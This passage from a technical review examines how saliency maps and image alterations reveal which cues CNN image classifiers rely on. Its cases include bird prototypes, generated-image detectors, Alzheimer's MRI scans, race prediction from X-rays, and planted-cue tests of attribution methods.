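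Other experiments support the same conclusion. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that adversarially trained ImageNet networks did better than standard ones on repainted pictures, black-and-white pictures and silhouettes. *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (2021) repeated the shuffling with a scene containing a dog. A standard network still predicted a dog breed when the picture was split into a 7 × 7 grid of shuffled patches, while a network trained on repainted pictures was more sensitive to shuffling.

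The type of attack used in training also matters. Zhang and Zhu trained networks against pictures with small spatial distortions instead of altered pixel values. These networks' maps were quite different from those of the other adversarially trained networks, so a reviewer can't assume that every adversarially trained network follows contours.

### Attribution by scale

Some methods also divide the attribution at each location among details of different sizes. They use a wavelet transform, which splits a picture into a coarse version and several layers of increasingly fine detail. For example, in a row of four pixels with the values 9, 7, 3 and 5, the simplest wavelet, the Haar wavelet, replaces the first pair with its average, 8, and a difference of 1 on either side, and the second pair with 4 and a difference of −1. It then replaces the averages 8 and 4 with their own average, 6, and a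 difference of 2. The first pixel, 9, is now the sum of the overall average, 6, a coarse difference of 2 and a fine difference of 1.

The transform loses no information, so a program can reconstruct the picture and calculate how the class score depends on each component. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, do this with gradients. If *z* is the set of wavelet components and $\mathcal{W}^{-1}$ turns them back into a picture, the simplest version of their map is

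$$\gamma(z) = \left|\frac{\partial f_c\big(\mathcal{W}^{-1}(z)\big)}{\partial z}\right|$$

where $f_c$ is the score of class *c*. They also apply integrated gradients to the same components.

An earlier method weakens groups of wavelet components, reconstructs the picture and measures how much each group contributes to the variation in the output. *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution* (Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a photograph of a fox in which an ordinary heatmap highlighted an ear and a hind leg. On the ear, the network used details of 1 to 2 pixels, which the researchers identify as fur, and details of 2 to 4 pixels, which they identify as the ear's shape. On the leg, the network used only details of 4 to 8 pixels, which they interpret as the leg's overall shape.

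Breaking attributions down by scale can distinguish models whose ordinary maps might look alike. Across 1,000 ImageNet pictures, Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues found that a standard ResNet relied more on fine scales than three adversarially trained ones did. This agrees with Zhang and Zhu's frequency test, but the researchers obtained it from attributions alone. When they merged the 2023 method's scales into a single spatial map, its attributions became worse at predicting the effect of removing features. Its score on this test for a ResNet-50 fell from 0.191 to −0.037.

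The 2023 paper goes further and claims that the method shows whether a model relies more on textures or shapes. That claim needs more evidence, because the size of a detail doesn't determine whether it belongs to a texture or a shape. A stripe may be 3 pixels wide on a distant zebra and 30 on a close one. A sharp outline also contributes to the finest scale, because the brightness changes abruptly from one pixel to the next.

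Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues explain that the importance of a given scale at a given location doesn't depend on the choice of wavelet, but its interpretation does. The Haar wavelet describes a picture in terms of sudden changes and edges, while the smoother Daubechies wavelets bring out more of the texture. A ResNet had an insertion score of 0.422 and a deletion score of 0.078 with either type. So if one map shows edges and the other shows texture, both may still describe the same dependence.

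The comparison also needs to include an untrained network, since even networks with random weights tend to favour coarse scales. Colour needs a separate test because the 2023 method applies the same mask to the red, green and blue channels, so it cannot show whether the network uses the fox's orange or the pattern of its fur.

### Attribution by internal concept

Another way to divide a heatmap is by the network's internal channels. A CAM can give a zebra's stripe and its ear the same value, even though different feature maps produce those values. Concept relevance propagation, introduced in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, separates the channels' contributions.

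Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) starts like layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), but at a chosen layer it sets the relevance of every channel except one to zero and then continues to the pixels. The map shows where in the image that channel's evidence came from, and its values add up to the channel's share of the prediction. To find out what the channel responds to, the method searches a dataset for the pictures in which the channel was most relevant and shows only the relevant parts.

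One example is a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker with a spotted breast. The ordinary map mainly highlighted the head, with its black eye and red stripe. In the separate maps, one channel responded to red spots and another to black eyes, both on the head. Two more responded to dots on the body, and a fifth to elongated dots and stripes on the wings. Yet the dotted texture was the most relevant feature for the prediction. A likely reason is that the dots cover a large area, so their total relevance can be high while each pixel's value is low. Texture evidence can therefore look weaker in a heatmap than it is.

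The method narrows down what the network might be using, but people still have to name the channels. The researchers say they chose names such as "red spot" based on their "subjective understanding" of the example pictures. All the examples for that channel are red, which suggests that colour matters. If they are also all small and round, we can't tell from them whether the channel would respond to a red stripe or a yellow spot. Changing the spot's hue, texture and shape one at a time could answer this. Researchers have done this with prototypes, the stored image parts that some classifiers compare with new pictures.

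A channel may also combine several properties. The researchers call one VGG-16 channel "animal on branch". When they traced its relevance further back, they found contributions from channels for feathers, threads or fur and from others for horizontal structures. A single property can also be spread over several channels, as the flicker's dots were. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026), which applies the method to a CNN for genetic sequences, still treats each filter as one concept. This makes the calculation precise, but the filter may not correspond to one property a person would recognise.

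The network's designers can instead choose the names in advance. In *Semantically Interpretable Activation Maps*, Marcos, Lobry and Tuia (2019) built a network that rates the beauty of British landscapes using maps of 33 attributes, such as ocean, trees and farming. For training, they used a separate set of photographs in which people had labelled these attributes. The score is a weighted sum of the attribute maps, so a user can see how much each attribute contributed and where.

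This had little effect on the accuracy of the ratings. The typical error was 1.01 points, compared with 0.987 for an unrestricted network. The attribute maps were less reliable, with an average precision of 0.418 out of a possible 1. Even a correct name would not identify the visual cue, because the map for "trees" could depend on the colour green, the texture of leaves or the outline of a trunk.

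## Cases where altered images settled what the map left open

When a heatmap cannot separate two cues, researchers can change one of them and see what happens to the model's output. They can give the altered images to a trained model, as Burgert and colleagues did with ImageNet photographs, to test which cues it relies on. They can also train a new model on the altered images to test which cues are available to learn from.

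Suppose a classifier labels 95% of animal photographs correctly, but only 40% after an experimenter paints over every coat pattern. This suggests that the classifier relied on coat patterns. Suppose also that a second classifier, trained from the start on the painted photographs, labels 93% of them correctly. This shows that outlines and other cues are enough to nearly match the first classifier's accuracy. It isn't evidence that the first classifier ignored the coats, because it concerns a different model.

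Retraining is more informative about the original classifier when the new one fails. If the new classifier did no better than chance, the painted photographs would probably contain no usable cue, and the original must have used something the paint covered. But training can also fail for other reasons, such as too few images.

A fixed model may fail on altered images just because they are unlike anything in its training set. Retraining avoids this problem but replaces the model under study.

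### Bird prototypes

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, studied a bird classifier called ProtoPNet. Its prototypes are small patches of training photographs, ten for each of 200 species. A heatmap shows where a new photograph resembles a given prototype. Like a map of importance for the class score, it doesn't show which features of the highlighted region matter. A patch on a pelican's head contains white feathers, an orange beak and the beak's shape, and any of them could explain the match.

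One prototype was a patch showing a bird's webbed feet. The location was precise and the feet were easy to recognise, so a reader might well have concluded that the classifier was detecting web-footed birds.

Nauta and colleagues altered the photographs and kept the trained model fixed to find out which property mattered. They reduced contrast by blending each picture with a uniform grey, and saturation by blending it with its greyscale version. They also shifted the hue, which could turn a blue bird purple. They displaced the pixels along a wave to disturb shape, and applied a filter that smooths fine detail to weaken texture.

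ProtoPNet turns a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid with 128 numbers in each cell and finds the place on the grid that is closest to the prototype. If *d* is the squared distance between the two, their similarity is

$$g = \log\left(\frac{d+1}{d+\varepsilon}\right)$$

where *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The importance of a characteristic in one photograph is the amount by which similarity falls after the alteration:

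$$\phi_{\text{local}} = g - \hat g$$

Here $\hat g$ is the similarity in the altered photograph, measured at the same place as in the original. Suppose the distance in the original is 0.1, which gives a similarity of about 2.40. If a change of hue raises the distance to 0.5, the similarity falls to 1.10 and the score for hue is 1.30. If warping the shape raises the distance only to 0.12, the score for shape is 0.16.

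To describe a prototype in general, the researchers averaged these scores over all the training photographs, with more weight for photographs that resembled the prototype:

$$\phi_{\text{global}} = \frac{\sum_k \phi_{\text{local},k}\; g_k}{\sum_k g_k}$$

The weights matter because most photographs don't contain the part in question. If a photograph shows no feet, changing its hue hardly affects its similarity to a prototype of feet. In a simple average, such photographs would make hue seem unimportant.

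The comparison also requires alterations of similar strength, since a drastic change of hue would have more effect than slight smoothing. Nauta and colleagues measured strength by how far an alteration moved the network's internal representation of a photograph. They adjusted all five alterations until the average distance over the training photographs was 0.0002. At this strength, people could clearly see the changes, but the altered pictures stayed close to the originals in the network's representation. This reduces the risk that the network failed because the pictures were unfamiliar.

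When strength is matched in this way, a network that is very sensitive to hue overall needs only a small hue shift to reach 0.0002. The scores can therefore show that one prototype depends more on hue than another, but they are a poor guide to whether the whole network depends more on hue than on texture.

For the webbed-feet prototype, hue mattered most and shape mattered little. The researchers then looked at the unaltered test photographs of other species that had the highest similarity to this prototype. These birds had red feet, so the prototype had matched the colour of the feet and not the webbing. The model's unfamiliarity with altered pictures cannot explain this result, because the check didn't use any. However, it covers only a few photographs, and Nauta and colleagues chose the example because it was misleading.

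Other prototypes were misleading in different ways. One seemed to show a red eye, but hue mattered little, and the most similar test photographs had dark and light stripes around the eye. A green patch from a spotted catbird matched a patch of another colour because both had dots. Four prototypes of the white pelican looked much alike, but their scores for one test photograph differed in what they depended on, which was mainly shape and contrast for one, hue for two and texture for one. The prototypes' heatmaps could not have shown these differences.

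The statistical support is weaker than Nauta and colleagues suggest. They calculated the scores separately from training and test photographs and reported no significant difference between the two sets. But they give extremely small p-values, which would normally indicate a significant difference. With 2,000 prototypes, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the scores may still be stable. A correlation between each prototype's two scores would be better evidence. They also acknowledge that the alterations may overlap, because smoothing the texture could slightly change the shape.

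### Detectors of generated images

Converting images to greyscale showed that networks that detect computer-generated pictures relied on colour. Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues examined a publicly available ResNet-50 detector in *Discovering Transferable Forensic Features for CNN-generated Images Detection* (2022). The detector's developers had trained it on fakes from only one image generator, ProGAN, but it also recognised fakes from six others, and nobody knew which trace the generators had in common.

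The researchers applied two heatmap methods, LRP and the product of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, to fakes that the detector had identified with at least 95% confidence. The highlighted pixels appeared random. With an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the same methods highlighted cats' eyes and whiskers in the same pictures. The methods therefore worked on these pictures, but the detector's evidence had no recognisable location.

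Chandrasegaran and colleagues next ranked the detector's roughly 27,000 feature maps by their relevance to the "fake" score. When they switched off the top 114, the detector recognised only 3.2% of the ProGAN fakes. With 114 random feature maps switched off instead, it recognised 96.1%. They then traced the strongest response of each important feature map back to the pixels and found that many of these maps responded to areas of a particular colour.

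To test this, they converted the fakes to greyscale and gave them to the unchanged detector. For each of the six other generators, the median probability the detector assigned to "fake" fell by more than 89%. A second detector, based on EfficientNet, showed the same effect. Most of the important feature maps in the ResNet also responded less strongly without colour (85% of them on ProGAN fakes), which connects the fall in the output to the features the detector had depended on.

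The detector may have relied on colour information that a person would not notice. Greyscale conversion removes visible colour, but it also removes small mismatches between the red, green and blue channels, which a generator might leave behind. Chandrasegaran and colleagues hypothesise that generators fail to reproduce the full range of colours in real photographs.

They then trained new detectors with half the training pictures, real and fake, in greyscale. The new detectors assigned similar probabilities to fakes with and without colour. The pictures therefore contained other usable cues, although the original detectors had relied heavily on colour. If the researchers had tested only the new detectors, they could have concluded that colour was unimportant.

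The new detectors still responded to colour, although the new ResNet could work without it. In that network, 55% of the important feature maps were less active on greyscale versions of the ProGAN fakes.

### Brain scans and Alzheimer's disease

Shape was nearly sufficient for a CNN to identify Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, although texture might have been expected to matter. The disease shrinks parts of the brain and also changes the contrast between grey and white matter. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) tested which of these changes a CNN needs. They used 990 magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. They kept all scans of each person in the same part of the data split, so the network could not succeed by recognising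 people from training.

Skull-stripping, an early step in many studies, removes the skull and other tissue outside the brain. It leaves the brain on an empty background, with a sharp edge that the original scan lacks. The researchers compared skull-stripped scans with scans of the whole head, and made binarised versions of both. Binarisation sets every point to 1 if it is brighter than a threshold and to 0 if it is darker, which removes the differences in brightness between grey and white matter.

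The threshold, a percentage of the typical brightness of white matter, determines how much anatomy remains. The lowest, 13.75%, leaves little more than a solid silhouette of the brain. Higher thresholds also reveal the fluid-filled ventricles and the shape of the hippocampus, which shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. The researchers trained new networks with the same architecture for each version. The table gives their average accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

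| Version of the scans | Whole head | Skull-stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Original grey values | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Binarised at 13.75% | about 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Binarised at 27.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Binarised at 41.25% | 78.0% | 81.6% |

The outline of the skull-stripped brain was enough for 78% accuracy. With the inner contours as well, the networks matched those trained on the original grey values. Accuracy varied by about four or five percentage points between training runs, so the differences in the skull-stripped column are small. The networks trained on whole-head scans did worse at every threshold.

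Tinauer and colleagues also made heatmaps with LRP, and most of the relevance was at the boundary of the brain tissue. This looks medically plausible because shrinkage is visible there. But skull-stripping increases the boundary's already strong contrast, so the map alone cannot show whether the network used the position of the edge or the brightness of the tissue beside it.

The researchers write that the average heatmaps for binarised scans "closely resemble" those for the original scans, but the resemblance seems looser by their own measurements. Heatmaps from the network trained on skull-stripped scans had correlations of 0.51 to 0.58 with those from its three binarised counterparts. For the areas with the top 10% of relevance, the overlap was 0.15 to 0.17, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two cover. If the two areas are equal in size, less than a third of each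 is shared.

The maps were still much more alike than those of the skull-stripped and whole-head networks, for which the correlation was at most 0.23 and the overlap of the top areas about 0.01. Structural similarity, another measure, ranged from 0.80 to 0.91. These high values mean little here, because a whole-head network whose maps had a correlation of only 0.08 with the reference also scored 0.87. Averaging over many scans may also have made the maps look more alike than they were for individual people.

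Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks rely mainly on volume and shape rather than on changes within the tissue. The accuracy figures do not establish this for the network trained on the original scans, because each figure for binarised scans comes from a new network. The figures show that texture is unnecessary for this level of accuracy, but the original network could have used it anyway. To test whether it did, researchers would keep that network fixed and change the grey values inside the brain but not the contours. Modest changes would be better than full binarisation, which would produce scans unlike any the network had been trained on.

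The paper calls a network's use of the brain's outline a shortcut, which is partly a matter of judgement. Skull-stripping creates the sharp edge, but the edge also contains information about shrinkage, which doctors already use as a sign of the disease. The comparison shows that preprocessing makes this cue easier for a network to use, but it doesn't show that the cue is medically irrelevant.

### Race prediction from X-rays

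Altering X-rays ruled out several simple explanations but did not identify the cue. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they define as a social construct rather than a biological one. Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from such images. On one large collection of chest X-rays, the networks' AUROC was about 0.98 for each of three groups (0.5 is chance). Body-mass index, recorded diagnoses and breast density predicted race far less well than the images did.

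The heatmaps were uninformative. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that radiologists found no consistent anatomical pattern in Grad-CAM maps from several kinds of scan. The researchers then covered the highlighted region of each chest X-ray with a rectangle and tested the network again without retraining it. Performance fell, but the network still did better than chance.

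The two versions of the study differ on how much of the network's performance remained. Gichoya and colleagues report AUROC values of at least 0.67. Banerjee and colleagues write that the values stayed above 0.86, but their table lists 0.88 for Asian patients and 0.79 for Black and White patients, down from 0.93 and 0.94. All these figures support the conclusion that the network could use evidence outside the highlighted region, but they do not show that the highlighted region was unimportant. Covering an equally large area elsewhere would show whether that region mattered more than the rest of the image.

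To compare coarse structure with fine texture, the researchers filtered the X-ray images by spatial frequency. They used a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, and plotted the broadest waves at the centre and the finest at the edge. A low-pass filter keeps only the waves inside a circle around the centre, which blurs the image. A high-pass filter removes those waves and keeps the fine detail. They trained and tested a new network for each filter and circle size.

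With low-pass filtering, performance stayed high until the circle was only about 10 units across, by which point the pictures were very blurred. With high-pass filtering, it stayed high up to a diameter of 100, although the radiologists could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays. When Banerjee and colleagues kept only a narrow band of frequencies, the AUROC for White patients was 0.86 for diameters 10 to 25, 0.84 for 100 to 125, and 0.75 for 125 to 150. The images therefore contained predictive information at coarse, medium and fine scales.

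These networks were all new, so the results do not show which scale the original network used.

The study also tested a fixed network. When Gichoya and colleagues blurred the test images without retraining, the AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.72. Added noise reduced it to between 0.74 and 0.80. In contrast, new networks trained on low-pass filtered images did well over a wide range of filter settings. The original network may have relied on fine detail that the new networks learned to do without. It may also have failed because it had never seen blurred X-rays. The blur and the low-pass filters were not matched in strength, so the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

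Information about race was spread across the image, as it was across the frequencies. Banerjee and colleagues divided each X-ray into nine squares and trained new networks with one square missing. The AUROC stayed at 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square they removed. Networks trained on a single square scored between 0.60 and 0.88, with the best results in the top row. This redundancy limits what hiding one region can reveal and could explain why the heatmaps had no consistent focus.

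The researchers could not identify the property responsible. In a later study of heart ultrasound videos, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex well but race less accurately, and their race predictions did not transfer well between institutions. The study suggests that the networks predicted race indirectly, through characteristics that differ between racial groups in large patient populations. This may not hold for X-rays, where Gichoya and colleagues found that performance did transfer to other hospitals.

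### Camera recognition on bottle codes

Jackson, Bonner and colleagues (2020), in *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task*, identified an unwanted cue without making a saliency map of their classifier. They trained CNNs to distinguish two manufacturers' shampoo bottles by tiny differences in the printed batch codes. In one training set, all the photographs of one manufacturer's bottles came from two phone models and all those of the other's came from two different models, so the networks could learn to recognise the phone and ignore the printing.

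The researchers used a test set in which each phone had photographed both manufacturers' bottles equally often. A ResNet-34 trained on the biased set scored 50.5%, no better than guessing, while the same architecture trained on balanced data scored 97.4%. The biased network assigned every photograph from the first two phones to the first manufacturer, and nearly all those from the other two to the second. This is strong evidence that it relied on differences between the phones. The researchers separated the cues by choosing unaltered photographs, so unfamiliar images are not a likely explanation for the errors.

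The paper's heatmaps show how well a network could identify the phone from a small crop at each point in the photograph, so they are not saliency maps. Accuracy was about the same everywhere, which means the phone leaves its trace on the batch code too, and a saliency map that highlighted the code would have been misleading.

To find out what distinguishes the phones, Jackson and colleagues trained new networks to recognise the phone from altered photographs. Random changes in colour and contrast hardly affected the ResNet-34, which still identified the phone 99% of the time. They take this as evidence that global colour differences are not the main cue, but it shows only that the new networks can do without them. The earlier networks might still have used them.

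Binarised photographs gave the opposite result. They kept the printed dots but removed colour and texture, and most of the networks did little better than chance at identifying the phone. This suggests that the positions of the dots, which lens distortion would change, do not reveal the phone. But the networks also failed to identify the manufacturer from these pictures, so binarisation may have removed too much or made training too difficult. These results and the success of networks trained on crops of 32 × 32 pixels suggest that the networks use fine texture, perhaps from the phones' image-processing software, although the researchers do not regard this as conclusive.

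### How the cases compare

The table compares the five cases. "Fixed" includes the test for which the researchers selected photographs instead of altering them.

| Case | Heatmap | Was it reassuring? | Change to the images | Model | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird prototype | Patch on webbed feet | Yes, but misleading | Hue, texture, shape, contrast, saturation | Fixed | The match depends mainly on red |
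| Generated images | No recognisable pattern | No | Greyscale | Fixed | The detectors rely on colour |
| Generated images | No recognisable pattern | No | Greyscale in half of training | Retrained | Other cues are available |
| Alzheimer's disease | Edge of the brain | Partly | Binarisation | Retrained | Contours are nearly sufficient |
| Race from X-rays | No consistent region | No | Highlighted region covered | Fixed | Evidence exists outside that region |
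| Race from X-rays | No consistent region | No | Frequency filters | Retrained | Information is available at many scales |
| Bottle codes | None of the classifier | Not applicable | Phones balanced between manufacturers | Fixed | The network relies on the phone |
| Bottle codes | None of the classifier | Not applicable | Binarisation, colour changes, small crops | Retrained | Fine texture probably reveals the phone |

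The bird prototype is the only case here in which a map looked sound and a change of colour or texture then showed that the obvious reading was wrong. Clear published cases of this kind seem to be rare, possibly because researchers who find a reassuring map have little motive to test it further. Their rarity is therefore only weak evidence that such maps are usually right.

### Tissue and skin images

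Some recent studies of tissue samples go no further than a reassuring saliency map. *A histopathology image–based computer-aided classification study for oral squamous cell carcinoma* used Grad-CAM on a classifier for mouth cancer. The maps highlighted thickened tissue and areas with dense cell nuclei, and the study concludes that the classifier relies more on tissue structure than on stain intensity. But a dye makes the nuclei visible, so areas with many nuclei are also heavily stained. The network also has a component designed to suppress colour, which is separate evidence for the conclusion. A more direct test would digitally change the stain's colour and strength without altering the tissue structure.

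*Nurr1 deficiency orchestrates a coupled liver–gut pathological axis* used heatmaps to check whether classifiers had learned biological features or technical artefacts. For liver scarring, the map highlighted deposits of collagen, a protein the stain colours red. This makes it less likely that the classifier used something elsewhere on the slide, such as a mark or a fold, but it doesn't rule out an artefact in the stain itself. If the diseased samples had come from a batch with stronger dye, the difference would be most visible on the collagen.

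In dermatology, researchers have altered images with generative models, which can change a skin lesion in ways that simple filters can't. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier audit of five classifiers by DeGrave and colleagues, in which dermatologists examined generated pictures to see what had changed. The classifiers, which were held fixed, used the pigmentation of the lesion, as dermatologists do, but also the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. The audit did not compare these findings with a heatmap that had first looked sound.

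Generated changes are hard to confine to one property. Rahman and colleagues built an image generator with separate controls for seven features that doctors look for in suspicious moles, and a second network measured how much of each feature the generated pictures contained. Turning up the control for pigmentation raised the measured pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations, but it also raised another feature, a blue-white haze over the lesion, by 7.2. A classifier that responded to this control might have been responding to the haze. The first version of the generator also shifted the overall colour so much that about 80% of test pictures fell outside the normal range for real photographs. A correction reduced this to between 7% and 13%.

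To check whether their method could find the right feature, the researchers trained classifiers to detect one known feature each. In an early attempt, they chose training pictures with high and low haze, but the two groups differed more in their blood vessels than in haze. The method then reported a strong response to blood vessels, which was probably correct for that classifier, although the intended answer was haze. When they matched the groups on the other features, the method found the intended feature in all 16 classifiers.

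They also trained 18 classifiers on randomly shuffled labels. These had learned nothing useful about melanoma, yet some of them responded significantly to the controls. A significant response therefore has to be compared in size with what such classifiers produce by chance. By that standard, the pigmentation control had a real effect on the melanoma classifiers. It raised the melanoma score in all 15 trained on one large collection, and the effect was about four times as large as in the classifiers with shuffled labels. Because the control also adds the haze, the result doesn't show how much of the effect is due to pigmentation.

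## What tests with planted cues and human readers show

Researchers can plant a cue by adding an artificial signal, such as a hospital's name in the corner of an X-ray, to the training images of one class. If they confirm that the model relies on the signal, they know what its heatmaps should highlight and can mark each map right or wrong. With ordinary photographs, they can only check whether a map highlights what they expected. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, give the example of a network that identifies a baseball bat by the hitter and the glove. A map that highlights the hitter and the glove would be accurate, but researchers who expected it to highlight the bat would mark it wrong.

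A planted cue can test a saliency map only if the model uses the cue. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) re-examined an earlier experiment in which the background always indicated whether the animal was a dog or a bird. A model trained on those pictures did well with the background alone and also with the animal alone. A map that highlighted the animal might therefore have been correct, although the experiment's designers had assumed that a correct map would highlight only the background.

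### A tag, stripes and a blurred background

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted cues in three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and identifying ten breeds of dog. The cue was a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background, and it appeared with only one class. In the hand X-rays, that class was "pre-puberty".

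To confirm that a network relied on a cue, they added it to images that the network had not assigned to the cue's class, *j*, and counted how often the prediction changed to *j*:

$$\text{spurious score} = P(\text{prediction with cue} = j \mid \text{prediction without cue} \neq j)$$

If the tag changes the model's prediction to "pre-puberty" for 90 of 100 such X-rays, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. They compared the two kinds of model in three ways.

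| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Meaning of a high similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Spurious model's map of an image with the cue, and a mask of the cue alone | The map marks the cue |
| Unknown cue | Both models' maps of images without the cue | The maps give no warning |
| False alarm | Both models' maps of images with the cue | The map looks similar whether or not the model uses the cue |

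They measured similarity with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The next table gives the results for the known cue.

| Method | Hands, tag | Hands, blur | Knees, tag | Knees, blur | Dogs, tag | Dogs, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
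| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.35 |

The maps marked the tag at least moderately well in most cases but largely failed to mark the blur. Results for the stripes were similar to those for the tag. The appendix has a second set of figures for the hand X-rays, which appears to measure the same thing but gives 0.49 to 0.92 for the blur. The two sets are hard to reconcile, and the paper's conclusions match the lower one.

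The blur was in the background, so overlap between the cue and the object doesn't fully explain the failure. One possible reason is that some methods favour high contrast, and a blurred area has little. The network might also have detected the blur where a sharp hand meets a soft background. A map of the hand's outline would then be accurate, even though it wouldn't match the mask. The similarity index may also contribute, because a speckled gradient map differs from a large uniform mask even if most of its high values are in the right area.

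The maps also often highlighted the tag when the model ignored it, which makes their success with the tag less impressive. Adebayo and colleagues compared normal models' maps of tagged images with the same mask. For the plain gradient on dogs, the similarity was 0.76 for normal models and 0.71 for spurious ones. The largest gap in the expected direction was for integrated gradients on hands, with 0.46 for normal models and 0.67 for spurious ones. This fits the 2026 watermark experiment, in which bright marks received attribution whether or not they had been informative in training. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it, unless the reader can compare the map with one from a model known to ignore the tag.

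A reader who doesn't know about the tag may only look at X-rays without it. On these images, maps from the two kinds of model had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such maps would not reveal the problem. The lower values show that the maps differed, but two normal models with different random starting weights might differ as much. A reader also usually has only one model to examine.

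### Measuring attribution inside the altered region

Zhou and colleagues made sure that their networks used the planted cue by making every other cue useless. They collected 1,200 photographs of each of several bird species and trained each network on a pair of species that are easy to confuse. They first assigned the labels at random, so nothing in the photographs predicted them, and then altered every picture with a positive label. A network that ignored the alteration would get about half of the 200 test pictures right. Of the 100 networks, 70 scored above 95%, which is practically impossible by luck.

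Zhou and colleagues gave each network one of five image alterations to learn: blur outside a central circle, darkening towards the centre, a hue shift within a vertical stripe, random noise in a stripe, or a small text watermark placed somewhere within a rectangle.

The effective region consists of all the pixels that the alteration could change. It also applies to the unaltered pictures, because a network can treat the absence of a watermark as evidence for the negative label. If $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel *i*, *D* the number of pixels and *F* the effective region, the share of attribution inside the region is

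$$\mathrm{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}$$

The share of saliency inside the region should be close to 100%, since nothing outside the region helps predict the label. For a uniform map, the share would equal the fraction of the picture that the region covers.

None of the five methods consistently placed close to 100% of the attribution in the informative regions. The best was SHAP, which divides a model's output among the pixels according to estimates of their average contribution. On average, it placed 69% of the attribution in regions that covered 40% of the picture. A pixel inside those regions therefore received roughly three times as much as one outside, but almost a third of the attribution was still on areas with no useful information. The other methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME, which estimates the importance of patches by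 hiding them in different combinations.

How well the maps marked an alteration depended strongly on its kind. They usually marked a watermark better when it was present than when it was absent, so they could mislead readers about the reason for a negative prediction. Zhou and colleagues also varied the strength of each alteration, for example by changing the watermark's font size from 7 to 15 pixels. SHAP marked larger watermarks better, so it was most useful for the ones a person would be most likely to notice without a map. No other combination of method and alteration improved consistently as the alteration became more visible.

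In another experiment, the original species labels remained partly informative. Each picture kept its label with probability *r* and otherwise got the opposite one, so the bird alone allowed an accuracy of at most *r*. To decide how much attribution the altered region should receive, Zhou and colleagues used the Shapley value, which averages what a cue adds on its own and what it adds to the other cues. For a perfect network, the alteration raises accuracy by 0.5 on its own, from 0.5 to 1, and by at least 1 − *r* when the bird is already available. The average of the two is at least (1.5 − *r*)/2. Since the total gain to be divided is 0.5, the region's fair share is at least

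$$\frac{(1.5 - r)/2}{0.5} = 1.5 - r$$

When *r* is 0.8, the region should therefore receive at least 70%. For watermarks, SHAP's share fell as *r* rose, as expected. The plain gradient followed the predicted range only when the watermark was present. For the other alterations, neither method showed this pattern.

### When the cue is on the object

The effective region is a poor standard when it is the whole object. Suppose researchers assign random labels to bird photographs, then tint every bird with a positive label red, but not the background. A network that scores 95% must use the tint, so a map that covers the bird exactly would get full marks. But, as with the two models on the grid, a network that recognises birds by their outline could produce the same map.

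*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) describes a simple CNN trained on coloured handwritten digits. Each digit has its own colour in the training set, but not in the test set. The network classified 100% of the training pictures correctly but only 23% of the test pictures. It labelled one test picture, a zero in the colour of the training nines, as a nine. Grad-CAM highlighted the zero, which is the right place because the misleading colour is on the digit, but a reader can't tell from the map that colour caused the error.

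Stammer and colleagues also tested whether a network improves when researchers correct its maps. They generated scenes of simple objects in three classes. One class always contained a large cube and a large cylinder, and the large cube was always grey in the training scenes. A CNN reached 99.6% accuracy on new scenes where that cube was still grey, but 70.3% when its colour varied and another planted correlation no longer held. The researchers then trained a CNN, adding a penalty when its Grad-CAM map differed from a mask of the relevant objects. Its maps highlighted those objects more clearly, but its test accuracy was 70.8%, barely above the earlier 70.3%.

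Correcting the maps helped more in a seven-class version, raising accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3%. Some of the original errors in that version may have come from the model relying on the wrong objects, which a spatial correction can fix.

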